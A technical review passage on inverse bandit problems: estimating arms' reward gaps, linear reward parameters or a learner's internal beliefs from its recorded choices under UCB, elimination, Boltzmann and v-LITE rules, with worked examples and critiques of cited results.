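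For a more realistic test, they used data from a search for charging protocols that make batteries last longer. They used real measurements and physical simulations to fit a Gaussian distribution to each protocol's lifetimes, then ran a UCB learner with α = 0.25 on these distributions. At high temperature, the protocols' expected lifetimes ranged from 573 to 1,208 charging cycles. Over 250 runs with 20 protocols, the error fell as the record got longer for all three protocols they tracked. They also placed a protocol with a similar lifetime at high and low temperature among four. Its estimate was more accurate at low temperature, where the lifetimes ranged from 901 to 962 cycles and UCB needed more pulls to distinguish the protocols.

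Only one of the battery experiments used a learner close to ordinary UCB, with α = 0.001. Guo and colleagues report that the error fell for all the protocols as the records lengthened from 25,000 to 45,000 to 70,000 rounds. The theory predicts only a modest improvement, since log T grows by about 10% over that range.

In another experiment, each arm was a fruit-fly gene and the reward measured how strongly a virus replicated with that gene switched off. The estimate for one gene was about equally accurate with 100, 200 or 400 genes in the experiment, which agrees with the weak dependence on K in the theorem.

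In all these experiments, the demonstrator ran the algorithm that the estimator assumed, with the same confidence width. The battery and gene experiments used realistic reward distributions, but a simulated learner made the choices. The experiments therefore confirm the mathematics but don't test whether the method works on choices made by somebody else's algorithm.

### An unknown confidence width

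The width formula contains constants that the observer may not know. Guo and colleagues themselves used a different constant for the batteries, where the rewards were less noisy. Within a single record, though, all such constants combine into one number B, with

C(n) = B / √n.

An unknown α acts like an unknown multiplier, because T is the same for every arm. Both estimators are proportional to B, so an observer who does not know B can still recover all the gaps up to one common factor.

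Suppose the running example had a third arm, which elimination dropped after 111 pulls. Its gap would be √(442/111), or about two, times arm 2's gap, whatever B is. An observer could infer this ratio, but not whether the gaps are 0.5 and 1 or 0.05 and 0.1. With only two arms there is no ratio to estimate, so the observer could infer only the ranking.

One outside measurement would set the scale of the gaps. A laboratory could rerun a single rejected configuration, measure how far it falls short of the best one, and rescale the other gaps to match. An error in that measurement would change every gap by the same proportion.

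The ratios depend on how the learner's margin for uncertainty shrinks with the number of pulls, n. If it shrank in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, the same pull counts would mean that the third arm was four times as far behind.

### Where the observer can know the algorithm

Petriconi and colleagues call this a white-box setting because the observer knows exactly how the learner decides. The assumption is most plausible for automated experiments. For example, *Best arm identification in multi-armed bandits with delayed feedback* (Grover, Markov and colleagues, 2018) presents elimination rules designed for searches over battery protocols and software settings. It gives the full formula for the confidence width, which depends on the pull count, the noise and a chosen error probability. The algorithm rejects an arm when that arm's upper bound falls below the lower bounds of enough other arms.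 The rules also use partial results from experiments that are still running, so an observer would need to know when each test started and stopped. With that information, the argument from before and after the switch should still apply.

The battery search from which Guo and colleagues took their data is a less suitable case because it did not use plain UCB. Its algorithm, described in *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* (Attia, Grover and colleagues, 2020), chose 48 protocols at a time and used each result to update its estimates for similar protocols. It could therefore leave 117 of the 224 protocols untested, and a protocol's pull count alone doesn't determine its uncertainty.

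The real record was also very short, with 185 batteries tested over 16 days. The shortest record in the simulation with α = 0.001 had 25,000 tests, which would take about 57 years if 48 batteries were tested at a time for 40 days each. Attia and colleagues predicted each battery's lifetime from its first four days, which would cut this to just under six years. They also published their estimated lifetimes for all 224 protocols, so nobody has to infer them from the choices. The method would be more useful for an experiment whose choices are known but whose results are lost or secret, but Guo and colleagues do not test it on one.

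Online systems can produce much longer records, but many of these concern people, who don't follow a published formula. Guo and colleagues suggest using their approach to infer what customers value, but they acknowledge that people choose partly at random, and they leave such learners to future work. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have people in mind from the start and don't assume a particular algorithm, but low regret alone then reveals at most the optimal action. This work has had little exchange with research that models how people learn. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) names only one earlier work that directly addresses the inverse bandit problem, and it is not Guo and colleagues' paper.

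## Estimating a reward shared across many actions

Guo and colleagues' estimators treat each arm separately, which suits a short list of unrelated options. A film service can't show a viewer each of its 4,000 films hundreds of times, but a viewer who likes one Western will probably like others. A linear bandit captures this similarity by representing each action as a list a of d numerical features and its mean reward as the inner product ⟨a, θ*⟩, a sum of those features weighted by θ*. Kong and colleagues used the same sum for arms whose descriptions change every round, but here the set of actions stays fixed.

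All the actions share the parameter vector θ*, so each reward also carries information about actions the demonstrator has never tried. An observer who can estimate the perhaps eight numbers in θ* can calculate the rewards of all 4,000 films.

### Why pull counts mislead

With unrelated arms, a demonstrator pulls an inferior arm to learn about that arm, so the pull count is evidence of its gap. In a linear bandit, it may pull an arm to learn about a different one. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) uses a standard example with two features, θ* = (1, 0) and three actions. Taking its small constant as 0.1, they are:

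- action 1, (1, 0), with a mean reward of 1
- action 2, (0, 1), with a mean reward of 0
- action 3, (0.9, 0.2), with a mean reward of 0.9

Whether action 3 beats action 1 depends on the second component of θ*. Action 2's reward measures that component directly, while action 3's reward barely changes with it. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give a formula for the lowest regret a good learner can achieve in the long run. In this example, the formula implies that a learner achieving that regret pulls action 2 about 8 log T times, or about 110 times in a million rounds, and hardly ever pulls action 3.

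An observer who applied the UCB formula to each action separately would estimate action 2's gap as 0.5, but the true gap is 1. If the demonstrator had pulled action 3 ten times, the same formula would give a gap of 1.66, but the true gap is 0.1. The observer would therefore rank action 2 above action 3, although action 3 is better.

### Phased elimination

Guha, James and colleagues (2024), in *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits*, estimate θ* from a single record of a demonstrator that uses phased elimination, the linear counterpart of successive elimination. The algorithm works in phases numbered ℓ, each with a tolerance ε = 2^(−ℓ), and keeps a set of active actions that might still be the best. In each phase it does the following:

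1. It chooses what share π(a) of the pulls to give each active action, so that its largest uncertainty about any active action's reward is as small as possible. Statisticians call this a G-optimal design.
2. It pulls each action 2d × π(a) × log(Kℓ(ℓ+1)/δ) / (ιε)² times, rounded up. K is the number of actions, δ is a chosen error probability, and ι is a constant below 1.
3. It estimates θ* by least squares from this phase's rewards alone.
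4. It drops every action whose estimated reward is more than 2ε below the highest estimate.

With high probability, every estimated reward in a phase is within ιε of the true reward. The best action's estimate is then never more than 2ε below the highest estimate, so the action is kept. An action that was kept in the previous phase but eliminated in this one has a gap between 2(1 − ι)ε and 4(1 + ι)ε.

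The design can give all the pulls to a few actions. In d dimensions, d(d+1)/2 actions are always enough, so in eight dimensions it needs at most 36, even if thousands are active. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, use this fact to prove a regret bound of order √(dT log K), which hardly depends on the number of actions, K. Because the design can skip actions, the algorithm can drop an action it has never pulled, and Guo and colleagues' estimators then have no switching round to use for that action.

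### Fitting the parameter to the dropped actions

The observer doesn't see the least-squares estimates, but Guha and colleagues assume that it knows which actions the algorithm dropped in each phase. The observer uses the last phase, where the tolerance is smallest and the dropped actions' rewards are known most precisely. It picks d of these actions that are well spread around the best action, assigns each the reward μ_best − 2(1 + ι)ε, and solves for the θ that gives these rewards.

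Suppose the actions are points all around a circle of radius 1, with θ* = (1, 0). The best action is (1, 0), with a reward of 1, and an action at an angle φ from it has a reward of cos φ. Let the last phase have ε = 1/64, and let ι be close to zero, so that the demonstrator's errors can be ignored. The actions dropped in this phase have gaps between 0.031 and 0.063, so they lie between about 14 and 20 degrees from the best action, on either side.

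The observer picks one action 15 degrees to one side of θ* and another 20 degrees to the other. Their true rewards are 0.966 and 0.940, but the observer assigns each a reward of 0.969. Solving the two equations gives an estimate of (1.015, −0.044), which is off by about 5% of θ*'s length. If the observer had picked both actions from the same side, at 15 and 20 degrees, the same assigned rewards would have given (0.925, 0.292), an error of 30%. When two actions are close together, a small error in their rewards causes a large error in the fitted vector.

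With more features, Guha and colleagues choose one action in each of d evenly spaced directions around the best action, like the corners of a triangle around its centre when d is 3. Their rule as written restricts only the size of each action's angle, so in two dimensions it allows two actions on the same side of the best one, although the proof assumes that the actions surround it.

### The shape of the action set

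The assigned rewards have an error of order ε, and the error in θ is roughly that error divided by the angle between the chosen actions and the best one. On a circle, an action with a gap of about 3ε is at an angle of order √ε from the best action, so the error in θ is also of order √ε. Each phase takes about four times as many rounds as the one before, so ε shrinks as T^(−1/2) and the error in θ as T^(−1/4).

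Guha and colleagues describe other shapes with a number w. They assume that in each of the d directions there is an action with a gap of about 3ε at an angle of at least about (3ε)^(1/w) from the best one. Roughly, the reward falls as the angle to the power w. With high probability, the relative error in θ then shrinks as

T^(−(w−1)/(2w)),

apart from logarithmic factors. A larger w means that the reward is flatter around the best action, so the observer can find actions that are far apart but almost equally good. When w is 1, as at a sharp corner, the angle shrinks as fast as the reward error, and the bound doesn't guarantee any improvement with more data.

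| Shape near the best action | w | Error | Rounds needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp corner | 1 | No guaranteed decrease | None guaranteed |
| Slightly rounded | 1.5 | T^(−1/6) | 64 × T |
| Circle or sphere | 2 | T^(−1/4) | 16 × T |
| Flatter | 4 | T^(−3/8) | about 6 × T |
| Nearly flat | Very large | close to T^(−1/2) | about 4 × T |

The proof needs a small repair. According to the proof, the algorithm drops any action whose gap is between 2(1 − ι)ε and 4(1 − ι)ε, but the lower limit should be 2(1 + ι)ε. The corrected range is empty unless ι is below 1/3, so the demonstrator must sample somewhat more than the theorem requires.

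### Why the error falls faster than with unrelated arms

Petriconi and colleagues note that, for unrelated arms and an ordinary low-regret learner, the lower bound on the error falls only as 1/√(log T). Guha and colleagues' lower bound for linear bandits is of order √(d/T), and it holds even for an observer who sees the rewards. To prove it, they shift θ* by a small amount s in a random direction. If the actions have length 1, a pull reveals on average only 1/d as much about a random direction as about the action's own direction. Over T rounds, the divergence between the records with and without the shift is therefore about s²T/(2d). The two cases are hard to tell apart until s exceeds about √(d/T).

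The two rates differ because of how much a good learner has to explore. On a circle, the best action has neighbours that are almost as good, and a learner can't rule them all out. For example, in the phase of phased elimination with ε = 1/64, the optimal design splits the pulls equally between the two outermost active actions, each about 20 degrees from the best one, and never pulls the best action. These pulls lose little reward but still measure the sideways component of θ*.

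Banerjee, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration in Linear Bandits with Rich Action Sets*, show that this doesn't depend on the algorithm. When the action set is curved around the best action like a sphere or an ellipsoid, any learner whose regret grows no faster than √T must collect information of order at least √T about every direction. The learner can therefore estimate θ* with an error of order T^(−1/4). When the actions are well separated, the guaranteed information is only of order log T. The faster rate therefore requires both a shared parameter and an action set that contains actions nearly as good as the best one.

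The demonstrator's regret still limits the observer's accuracy. On a circle, an action at a small angle φ from the best one loses about φ²/2 in reward and gives about φ² of information about the sideways component, so the total information is about twice the regret. By the same reasoning as for unrelated arms, no observer can get the error below the order of 1/√R(T). If the regret is of order √T, this limit is of order T^(−1/4), which Guha and colleagues' estimator achieves. The estimator is therefore about as good as possible on round sets, even though its error is far above √(d/T). The error falls faster than with unrelated arms because the regret is of order √T instead of log T.

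A finite catalogue of actions eventually runs out of near-ties. Once ε is below a quarter of the smallest gap, the algorithm has dropped every action except the best, and its later choices add no information. So the assumption about w can hold only up to some record length, which depends on how densely the actions fill the space.

### What the observer has to know

Guha and colleagues' observer needs the sequence of actions and their features, the active set in each phase, the parameters ι and δ, and the best action and its reward. It must also know that the demonstrator uses phased elimination, although they acknowledge that linear versions of UCB and Thompson sampling are more popular in practice.

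The active sets are probably the hardest to obtain. *Batched Stochastic Linear Bandits with 1-Bit Communication Constraints* (2026) explains that phased elimination keeps a set of plausible actions but plays only a small "core set" of them. In the circle example, the core set consists of the two outermost active actions, so the observer can infer the other active ones. With thousands of irregularly placed actions in eight dimensions, the observer would see at most 36 of them played in a phase and would not know which others were still active. Guha and colleagues still require the observer to know the active sets.

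Not knowing ι matters less, because ι affects the fit only through the assigned reward. In the circle example, varying ι over the whole range from 0 to 1 changes that reward by about 3%.

Guha and colleagues suggest that an observer who doesn't know the best action or its reward could use the most-pulled action instead and estimate rewards only up to an additive constant. The suggestion comes from the work on unrelated arms, and it doesn't work well here. In the circle example, the most-pulled action is near the edge of the active set, so it is a poor centre around which to choose the other actions. The midpoint of the active actions would be better.

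A more basic problem is that the observer may not know the best reward. The estimator assigns this reward to all d chosen actions, so changing it changes only the length of the fitted vector. If the observer believed that the best reward was 2 instead of 1, its estimates of θ* and of every gap would roughly double. The length of the estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the reward the observer was told, while the record determines its direction. An observer that knew only that the best reward was positive could still rank the actions, which is about as much as Kong and colleagues' imitation method provides. It could also roughly estimate the length from the elimination threshold, because it knows each dropped action's gap to within a factor of slightly more than two.

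### Simulations on three shapes

Guha and colleagues tested the estimator on 4,000 random actions from the surface of a diamond-like shape (the ℓ1 ball), a sphere (ℓ2) or a rounded cube (ℓ5). They ran 100 trials for each setting, with three to eight dimensions, three to six phases and a noise variance of 0.02. The table gives the error in the estimate of θ* as a fraction of θ*'s length, with the observer's error first and the demonstrator's second.

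| Shape | 3 dimensions | 5 dimensions | 6 dimensions | 8 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.247 / 0.053 | 0.464 / 0.230 | 0.499 / 0.401 | 0.587 / 1.392 |
| Sphere | 0.011 / 0.002 | 0.108 / 0.004 | 0.138 / 0.122 | 0.281 / 1.136 |
| Rounded cube | 0.054 / 0.083 | 0.247 / 0.178 | 0.338 / 0.249 | 0.379 / 0.722 |

In eight dimensions, the observer estimates θ* more accurately than the demonstrator on every shape. The observer has an advantage because it knows the best action and its reward, while the demonstrator doesn't. The demonstrator's final estimate also uses only data from the last phase, when the remaining actions are similar. Those data are enough to compare the remaining actions but not to estimate θ* in every direction. On two of the shapes, the demonstrator's error is above 1, so a vector of zeros would have been closer to θ*.

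A fairer comparison would be with an observer who ignores the record. On a sphere, the best action points roughly along θ*, so this observer can estimate θ* by multiplying the best action by its reward. If θ* is a random direction in eight dimensions, the best of 4,000 random actions is typically about 22 degrees away from it, which gives this guess an error of about 0.37, compared with 0.28 for the estimator. In three dimensions, the errors are about 0.03 for the guess and 0.011 for the estimator. The record helps, but much of the estimator's accuracy comes from the information the observer started with.

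The error fell as the records got longer on all three shapes. On log-log plots for six to eight dimensions, the slopes were between −0.41 and −0.49. The theory guarantees only −0.25 on a sphere and nothing at the corners of a diamond, yet the diamond's slopes were among the steepest. The simulations therefore don't confirm that w determines the rate. They also cover only four record lengths. In eight dimensions, 4,000 random points leave the area around each corner nearly empty, so the demonstrator may never have encountered the shape that the theory describes.

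### Inferring a viewer's taste from recommendations

For a more realistic test, Guha and colleagues used MovieLens 25M, which has 25 million film ratings by about 160,000 people. They sampled 6,000 users and 4,000 films and factorised the matrix of ratings, which gave each film a feature vector and each user a preference vector. They took a user's vector as θ*, ran phased elimination on the films for six phases, and estimated θ* from the record. They did the same with Amazon reviews of digital music. The table shows the average relative errors for ten randomly chosen users.

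| Dimensions | MovieLens: observer | MovieLens: demonstrator | Amazon: observer | Amazon: demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.286 | 0.004 | 0.125 | 0.002 |
| 4 | 0.367 | 0.036 | 0.365 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.364 | 0.140 | 0.429 | 0.366 |
| 8 | 0.503 | 0.463 | 0.396 | 0.595 |

With two features, the observer's error on MovieLens is about 77 times the demonstrator's. The demonstrator learned θ* almost exactly from the same noisy ratings, so noise can't explain the gap. The observer loses most of the accuracy because it sees only which films the algorithm dropped, and perhaps because the films are badly placed for the method. With eight features, the observer's error is 0.5, which could mean that the estimated taste has the right strength but points 29 degrees away from the true one.

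The demonstrator is the recommender, not the viewer. The experiment tests whether an outsider who sees what a service recommends to a viewer, but not the viewer's ratings, can infer the viewer's taste. The outsider can do so only roughly, even when they know the viewer's favourite film, how much the viewer likes it and which films the service is still considering. Guha and colleagues hope that such estimates could predict preferences for films the service has not shown. They report the error in the preference vector but not in predicted ratings, so the test doesn't show how well this would work.

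The simulated viewers also differ from real ones. The experiment generates their ratings from the linear formula plus noise, whereas real tastes fit such a formula only approximately. Lattimore and colleagues show that if the formula is off by up to ε for each action, their bound on a learner's regret grows by about ε√d log T per round. An observer would face the same misfit. The simulated viewers also receive far more recommendations than real viewers are likely to rate. Even with two features, the algorithm's formula requires at least 48,000 recommendations to one person in the last of the six phases, while the average MovieLens user has rated about 156 films.

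## Estimating rewards from randomised choices

Elimination and UCB learners reveal a reward gap when they switch between arms, whereas a learner that randomises its choices gives evidence in every round. If the learner picks actions with higher estimated rewards more often, and the observer knows the rule that turns those estimates into choice probabilities, the observer can measure the probabilities and invert the rule to recover differences in reward.

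Abdel Sadek and colleagues apply the idea to a learner whose choices stay equally random over time, and compare the estimated rewards with the true ones. Petriconi and colleagues apply it to learners whose choices become less random as they gather data, and try to infer what those learners believe.

### Boltzmann learners

A Boltzmann learner picks action a in round t with probability proportional to

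e^(β × R̂_t(a)),

where R̂_t(a) is its internal estimate of the action's reward. The number β sets how strongly it favours actions that look better. At zero it ignores the estimates, and at very large values it almost always picks the action with the highest one. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) traces this kind of rule to an axiom of choice that Luce published in 1959.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that the demonstrator's estimates approach the true rewards, without specifying how it learns. The largest error in these estimates each round, summed over T rounds, must grow no faster than T^α for some α below 1.

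The observer keeps track of p_t(a), the share of earlier rounds in which the demonstrator chose action a. The averaging estimator finds the rewards under which a Boltzmann learner would choose with exactly these frequencies. With K actions whose rewards add up to a known total S, it is

R_t(a) = (1/β) × [log p_t(a) − average of log p_t over all actions] + S/K.

In the running example, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. With β = 2, a demonstrator that has learned them chooses arm 1 in about 73% of rounds and arm 2 in about 27%. The estimated gap between the rewards is log(0.73/0.27)/2, or 0.497. With their sum fixed at 1, the estimated rewards are 0.749 and 0.251.

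Finding the gap requires knowing β, because the choice frequencies determine only the product of the two. A demonstrator with β = 4 and a gap of 0.25 would choose with the same frequencies as one with β = 1 and a gap of 1.

The error in the estimated gap also depends on how rare the worse action is. If arm 2's frequency is 0.27, an error of 0.001 in that frequency changes the estimated gap by only 0.0025. But if the frequency is 0.001 and is measured as 0.002, the estimated gap falls from 3.45 to 3.11, a change of about 0.35. If the demonstrator has never chosen an action, the estimated gap is infinite.

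### The error bound and two conjectures

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error about any action's reward in round t is at most

(2/(κβ)) × √(2 log(2K(T − 1)/δ) / (t − 1)) + (1/κ) × f(t − 1)/(t − 1).

Here f bounds the demonstrator's own total error, and κ is the smallest value among the observed frequencies and the probabilities that the true rewards would produce.

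The proof shows that the observed frequencies are close to the average of the demonstrator's choice probabilities so far, because each choice is a random draw from the current probabilities. That average is close to the probabilities under the true rewards because the demonstrator's estimates converge. Taking logarithms then multiplies any remaining error by up to 1/κ.

The second term accounts for choices the demonstrator made before it knew much. If it picked both arms equally often for 1,000 rounds and then behaved as if it knew the rewards, the estimated gap would be 0.44 after 10,000 rounds and 0.499 after a million. For a demonstrator whose total error grows as √t, with δ = 0.05, the first term of the bound is 0.022 after a million rounds and the second is 0.004. The bound is loose, since the actual sampling error in each reward would be around 0.0006.

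The guarantee also holds only once the demonstrator has chosen every action at least once. A viewer who picked uniformly at random from 4,000 films would need about 35,000 viewings on average to see them all, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may be of little use when there are many actions. For a demonstrator that moves between states, they run the same estimator separately in each state and give less weight to states the demonstrator rarely visits.

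The paper leaves open whether an observer can do as well at predicting the demonstrator's long-run choice probabilities. It measures the prediction error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities that the predicted and the true rewards would produce. The first conjecture is that some method keeps the total divergence over T rounds within a constant times β√(KT). The second allows for states, with a factor polynomial in the number of states and actions. Proving either conjecture would also bound the best-response error.

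Read literally, both conjectures are too strong, because they put no limit on how slowly the demonstrator learns. Suppose its estimates are (½, ½) in every round, while the true rewards are either (½ + h, ½ − h) or the reverse, with h = T^(α−1). Its total error is T^α, which the model allows. The demonstrator chooses each action with probability ½ in both cases, so the observer can't tell the cases apart, and in at least one of them the total divergence is about β²T^(2α−1)/2 or more. This grows faster than √T when α > ¾.

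For faster learners, the averaging estimator already achieves the conjectured growth in T on any given problem once every action has appeared, because the divergence depends on the squared errors in the probabilities, which shrink quickly. But the constant contains the reciprocal of the smallest choice probability, and this reciprocal grows exponentially with β. It is harder to determine whether another method could make the total divergence grow only in proportion to β.

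### A learner that never stops making mistakes

A Boltzmann learner with a fixed β does not have low regret. In the running example with β = 2, it continues to pull arm 2 in 27% of rounds even after it knows the rewards exactly. Its regret over a million rounds is about 134,000, compared with about 55 for UCB. The impossibility results are about low-regret learners, so the positive results for Boltzmann learners are not exceptions to them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the rule as a model of an inability to optimise, not of exploration.

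The next table gives the standard error of the gap that the observer estimates from these mistakes after a million rounds, assuming that the demonstrator already knows both means.

| β | Pulls of arm 2 | Regret | Typical error in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 378,000 | 189,000 | 0.0021 |
| 2 | 269,000 | 134,000 | 0.0011 |
| 5 | 76,000 | 38,000 | 0.0008 |
| 10 | 6,700 | 3,300 | 0.0012 |
| 20 | 45 | 23 | 0.0074 |

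The error is smallest at a β of about 5. At lower values, the choices depend too little on the rewards, and at higher values, the learner pulls arm 2 too rarely. For any fixed β, the number of pulls of arm 2 grows in proportion to the number of rounds T, so the error falls as 1/√T, compared with only 1/√(log T) for an ordinary low-regret learner. However, regret also grows in proportion to T. At β = 20, it is lower than UCB's after a million rounds, but after a billion it is about 23,000, compared with 83 for UCB.

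The error in the last row of the table is too small for a demonstrator that learns from noisy rewards. It is 0.007 after 45 pulls of arm 2, whereas an observer of UCB had a typical error of 0.095 after 110 pulls. With the noise of the running example, the demonstrator's estimate of arm 2's mean would be off by about 0.15 after 45 rewards, and this error would carry over to the observer's estimate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming rewards without noise.

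A Boltzmann rule has low regret only if β rises over time. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2017) show in *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* that for logarithmic regret, β must reach about log(tΔ²)/Δ by round t, even if the learner knows the means. In the running example, that is about 25 after a million rounds, when arm 2's probability is four in a million. They also show that if β exceeds 2 log t from the start, the learner can settle on the worse arm for good. For a gap of 0.1, β would have to reach 92 after a million rounds, but 2 log t is only 28. So no steadily rising schedule works for all gaps, because the rule ignores how many rewards each arm's average is based on.

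Poor learners can be informative in other ways too. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) considers a learner that receives rewards of 0 or 1, repeats its last action after a 1 and switches after a 0. If its two arms have mean rewards of 0.75 and 0.25, it spends a quarter of its time on the worse arm, and over a million rounds it collects about 125,000 less reward than it would by always choosing the better one. But each choice reveals the previous reward, so an observer who knows the rule can estimate the difference between the means to within about 0.001, as accurately as someone who saw every reward. Chan and colleagues conclude that a person who learns better is not always easier to assist.

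### Inferring beliefs instead of true rewards

A low-regret learner reveals the true gaps only slowly, so Petriconi and colleagues instead infer its internal gap estimates, round by round. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) is a precedent from medicine. It distinguishes what an agent ought to be optimising from what it appears to be optimising at a given time. The paper studies how donated livers are allocated to patients on the waiting list, using American records from 1995 to 2020. Each decision depends on eight features, such as the patient's age and whether the patient is on dialysis. If a new guideline tells doctors to give more weight to some feature, policymakers want to know whether the doctors did so, and they couldn't learn this from the feature's true effect on survival.

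Hüyük and colleagues offer two methods. The first assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule after each outcome. The second assumes only that beliefs drift smoothly from one decision to the next, so it can also represent an agent that gets worse. Both assume a Boltzmann rule for turning beliefs into choices, so even the second method needs a model of how the agent chooses.

### The v-LITE rule and its inversion

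Petriconi and colleagues use a choice rule that takes uncertainty into account. The demonstrator has a probability distribution for each arm's mean, with centre μ_a (its internal estimate) and standard deviation σ_a. It picks arm a with probability

q_a = v((μ_a − κ*) / σ_a),

where v is a fixed function that rises from 0 to 1, and κ* is the one threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An arm is likely to be picked if its estimate is high, and an arm whose estimate lies below the threshold is picked more often if it is uncertain.

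The rule comes from Menet, Hübotter and colleagues (2025), in *LITE*, who wanted a fast approximation to the probability that each arm is the best one, which Thompson sampling uses without computing it. If v is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, written Φ, then q_a is the probability that arm a's mean exceeds κ*, and the threshold acts as a stand-in for the value of the best arm. Another choice is

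Ψ(x) = exp(−(√(x² + 4) − x)² / 8).

*Variational Bayesian Optimistic Sampling* (2021) introduced the rule that uses Ψ and proved that its regret is of order √(KT), apart from logarithmic factors. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) replaces K in this bound with a measure of how much can be learned from the rewards, which may be far smaller than K when arms are similar. No such guarantee is known for Φ, but its probabilities are closer to those of Thompson sampling. In tests by Menet and colleagues, the average total variation distance from Thompson sampling was about 5% for Φ and 10% for Ψ on artificial examples, and 14% and 37% on a one-dimensional search problem.

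To see how the inversion works, suppose a demonstrator using Φ has made 100 pulls of arm 1 and 25 of arm 2, and its internal estimates of their rewards are 0.70 and 0.40. With a flat prior and a noise variance of 1, the standard deviations of these estimates are 0.1 and 0.2. The threshold is 0.60, which is one standard deviation below arm 1's estimate and one above arm 2's. The demonstrator therefore pulls arm 1 with probability Φ(1) = 84% and arm 2 with probability Φ(−1) = 16%.

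An observer who knows these probabilities applies the inverse of Φ and gets 1 and −1. It can compute the standard deviations itself, because they depend only on the pull counts, the prior and the noise. The internal gap is therefore

1 × 0.1 − (−1) × 0.2 = 0.3.

The unknown threshold cancels out. The observer does not need to see the rewards or know the demonstrator's initial estimates. It gets the demonstrator's gap of 0.3 instead of the true gap of 0.5.

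The inferred gap depends on the noise level the observer assumes. If the observer believed that the noise had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, both σ's would double, and so would the inferred gap. This error would not shrink with more pulls. Petriconi and colleagues test an observer who is right about the noise but wrong about the prior. They multiply the assumed prior variance of one arm by factors from 0.25 to 4, and find that the error is largest early on and then generally shrinks, as the formula predicts. If the true prior variance is 1 and the observer assumes 4, its σ is 0.89 instead of 0.71 after one pull, but 0.31 instead of 0.30 after ten.

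### Which rounds can be inverted

Like the averaging estimator, the inversion is unreliable when probabilities are small. An error of 0.01 in a probability of 0.4 changes the inverse of Φ by about 0.026, but the same error in a probability of 0.01 changes it by more than ten times as much. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only what they call relevant rounds, in which the demonstrator pulls an arm other than the one it pulled most over the whole record. Both arms must also have a probability of at least γ in that round, where γ is at most one half.

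If the observer's probabilities are all within η of the true values, and 2η is less than γ, the error in an inferred gap is at most cη times the sum of the two arms' standard deviations. Here c is the steepest slope of the inverse of v between γ − 2η and 1 − γ + 2η. A higher γ keeps c small but leaves fewer usable rounds.

The restriction also limits what the observer can learn. In their main test, Petriconi and colleagues set γ to 0.4. When a Thompson sampler gives two arms a probability of at least 40% each, the chance that one arm's draw beats the other's lies between 40% and 60%. The sampler's estimate of the gap between the arms is then at most a quarter of its standard deviation for that gap. After 25 pulls of each arm in the running example, the estimated gap is at most 0.07. An observer who always guessed zero would never miss the demonstrator's estimate by more than that, so a small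 error in these rounds does not by itself show that the method works well. The demonstrator has also barely begun to distinguish the two arms at that stage, so its belief is weak evidence about the true gap.

Petriconi and colleagues measure success by adding up the errors in the relevant rounds and dividing by T, the number of all rounds. For an exact v-LITE demonstrator, they prove that this averaged error is at most of order

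c × η × (√(G/T) + m/T),

where G measures how much the rewards can reveal about the arms, and m is the number of pulls of arms other than the most-pulled one. For a low-regret learner, both terms in the brackets go to zero.

But the averaged error goes to zero for almost any observer. In the running example, Thompson sampling pulls arm 2 only about a hundred times in a million rounds, so at most about a hundred rounds are relevant. Even if the inferred gap were off by 0.5 in every relevant round, the averaged error would be only 0.00005. The same proof covers an observer who always answers zero, with c × η replaced by the largest value of the inverse of v in relevant rounds. For Φ with γ = 0.4, this value is 0.25, while c × η is 0.14 if η is 0.05. Measuring the probabilities to within five percentage points therefore improves the guarantee by less than a factor of two.

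Petriconi and colleagues state that the measure combines accuracy with the share of relevant rounds, and that the observer cannot influence this share. They also report the average error within relevant rounds, which is a better guide to whether the inversion works.

### Estimating the choice probabilities

So far the observer has known the action probabilities or had good estimates of them. In practice it sees only one action per round, which is very little evidence about the probabilities. The easiest remedy is to watch a demonstrator that updates its beliefs only after each batch of n rounds. The probabilities stay fixed within a batch, so the observer can estimate them from the frequency of each action. In the example above, a batch of 500 rounds would let the observer estimate the internal gap of 0.3 with a standard error of about 0.02.

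Petriconi and colleagues test this with four arms, whose means are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and a demonstrator that uses Ψ. They run it 100 times for 20,000 rounds each, in batches of 500, 1,000 or 2,000. According to their theory, with 95% confidence, every estimated probability is within 0.094 of the truth for batches of 500, 0.064 for batches of 1,000 and 0.043 for batches of 2,000. The threshold γ must be more than twice this error, so at least 0.19 for batches of 500. In the simulations, larger batches made the frequencies more accurate, and a higher γ made the inversion more stable but left fewer rounds to invert.

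Large batches also make the demonstrator less informative, because it learns a lot between updates. All four arms start with the same prior, so in the first batch it picks each with probability 25%, and all its internal gaps are zero. After a batch of 500, it has pulled each arm about 125 times. If its estimates are then about right, it picks the second-best arm only 8% of the time. With γ between 0.19 and 0.25, most of the relevant rounds must come from the first batch, before the demonstrator has used any rewards.

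In one set of simulations without batches, the observer instead receives 100, 200 or 500 extra draws from the demonstrator's current probabilities in every round. These draws don't affect what the demonstrator learns. Over 2,000 rounds, 500 draws per round add up to a million extra actions. Collecting that many might be feasible with a copy of a program, but not with a person choosing films.

Only one set of simulations estimates the probabilities from the sequence of actions alone. The observer uses the frequencies over the last 20, 50 or 100 rounds, although the probabilities may change during that time. Petriconi and colleagues set γ to 0.2, which requires an error below 0.1. For a probability near one half, sampling alone gives a 20-round estimate a standard error of 0.11. The estimates generally improve as the demonstrator's probabilities stabilise, but by then few relevant rounds are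 left. The method has no guarantee, and the simulations use the true probabilities, which a real observer would not know, to decide which rounds are accurate enough to count.

### Demonstrators that follow a similar rule

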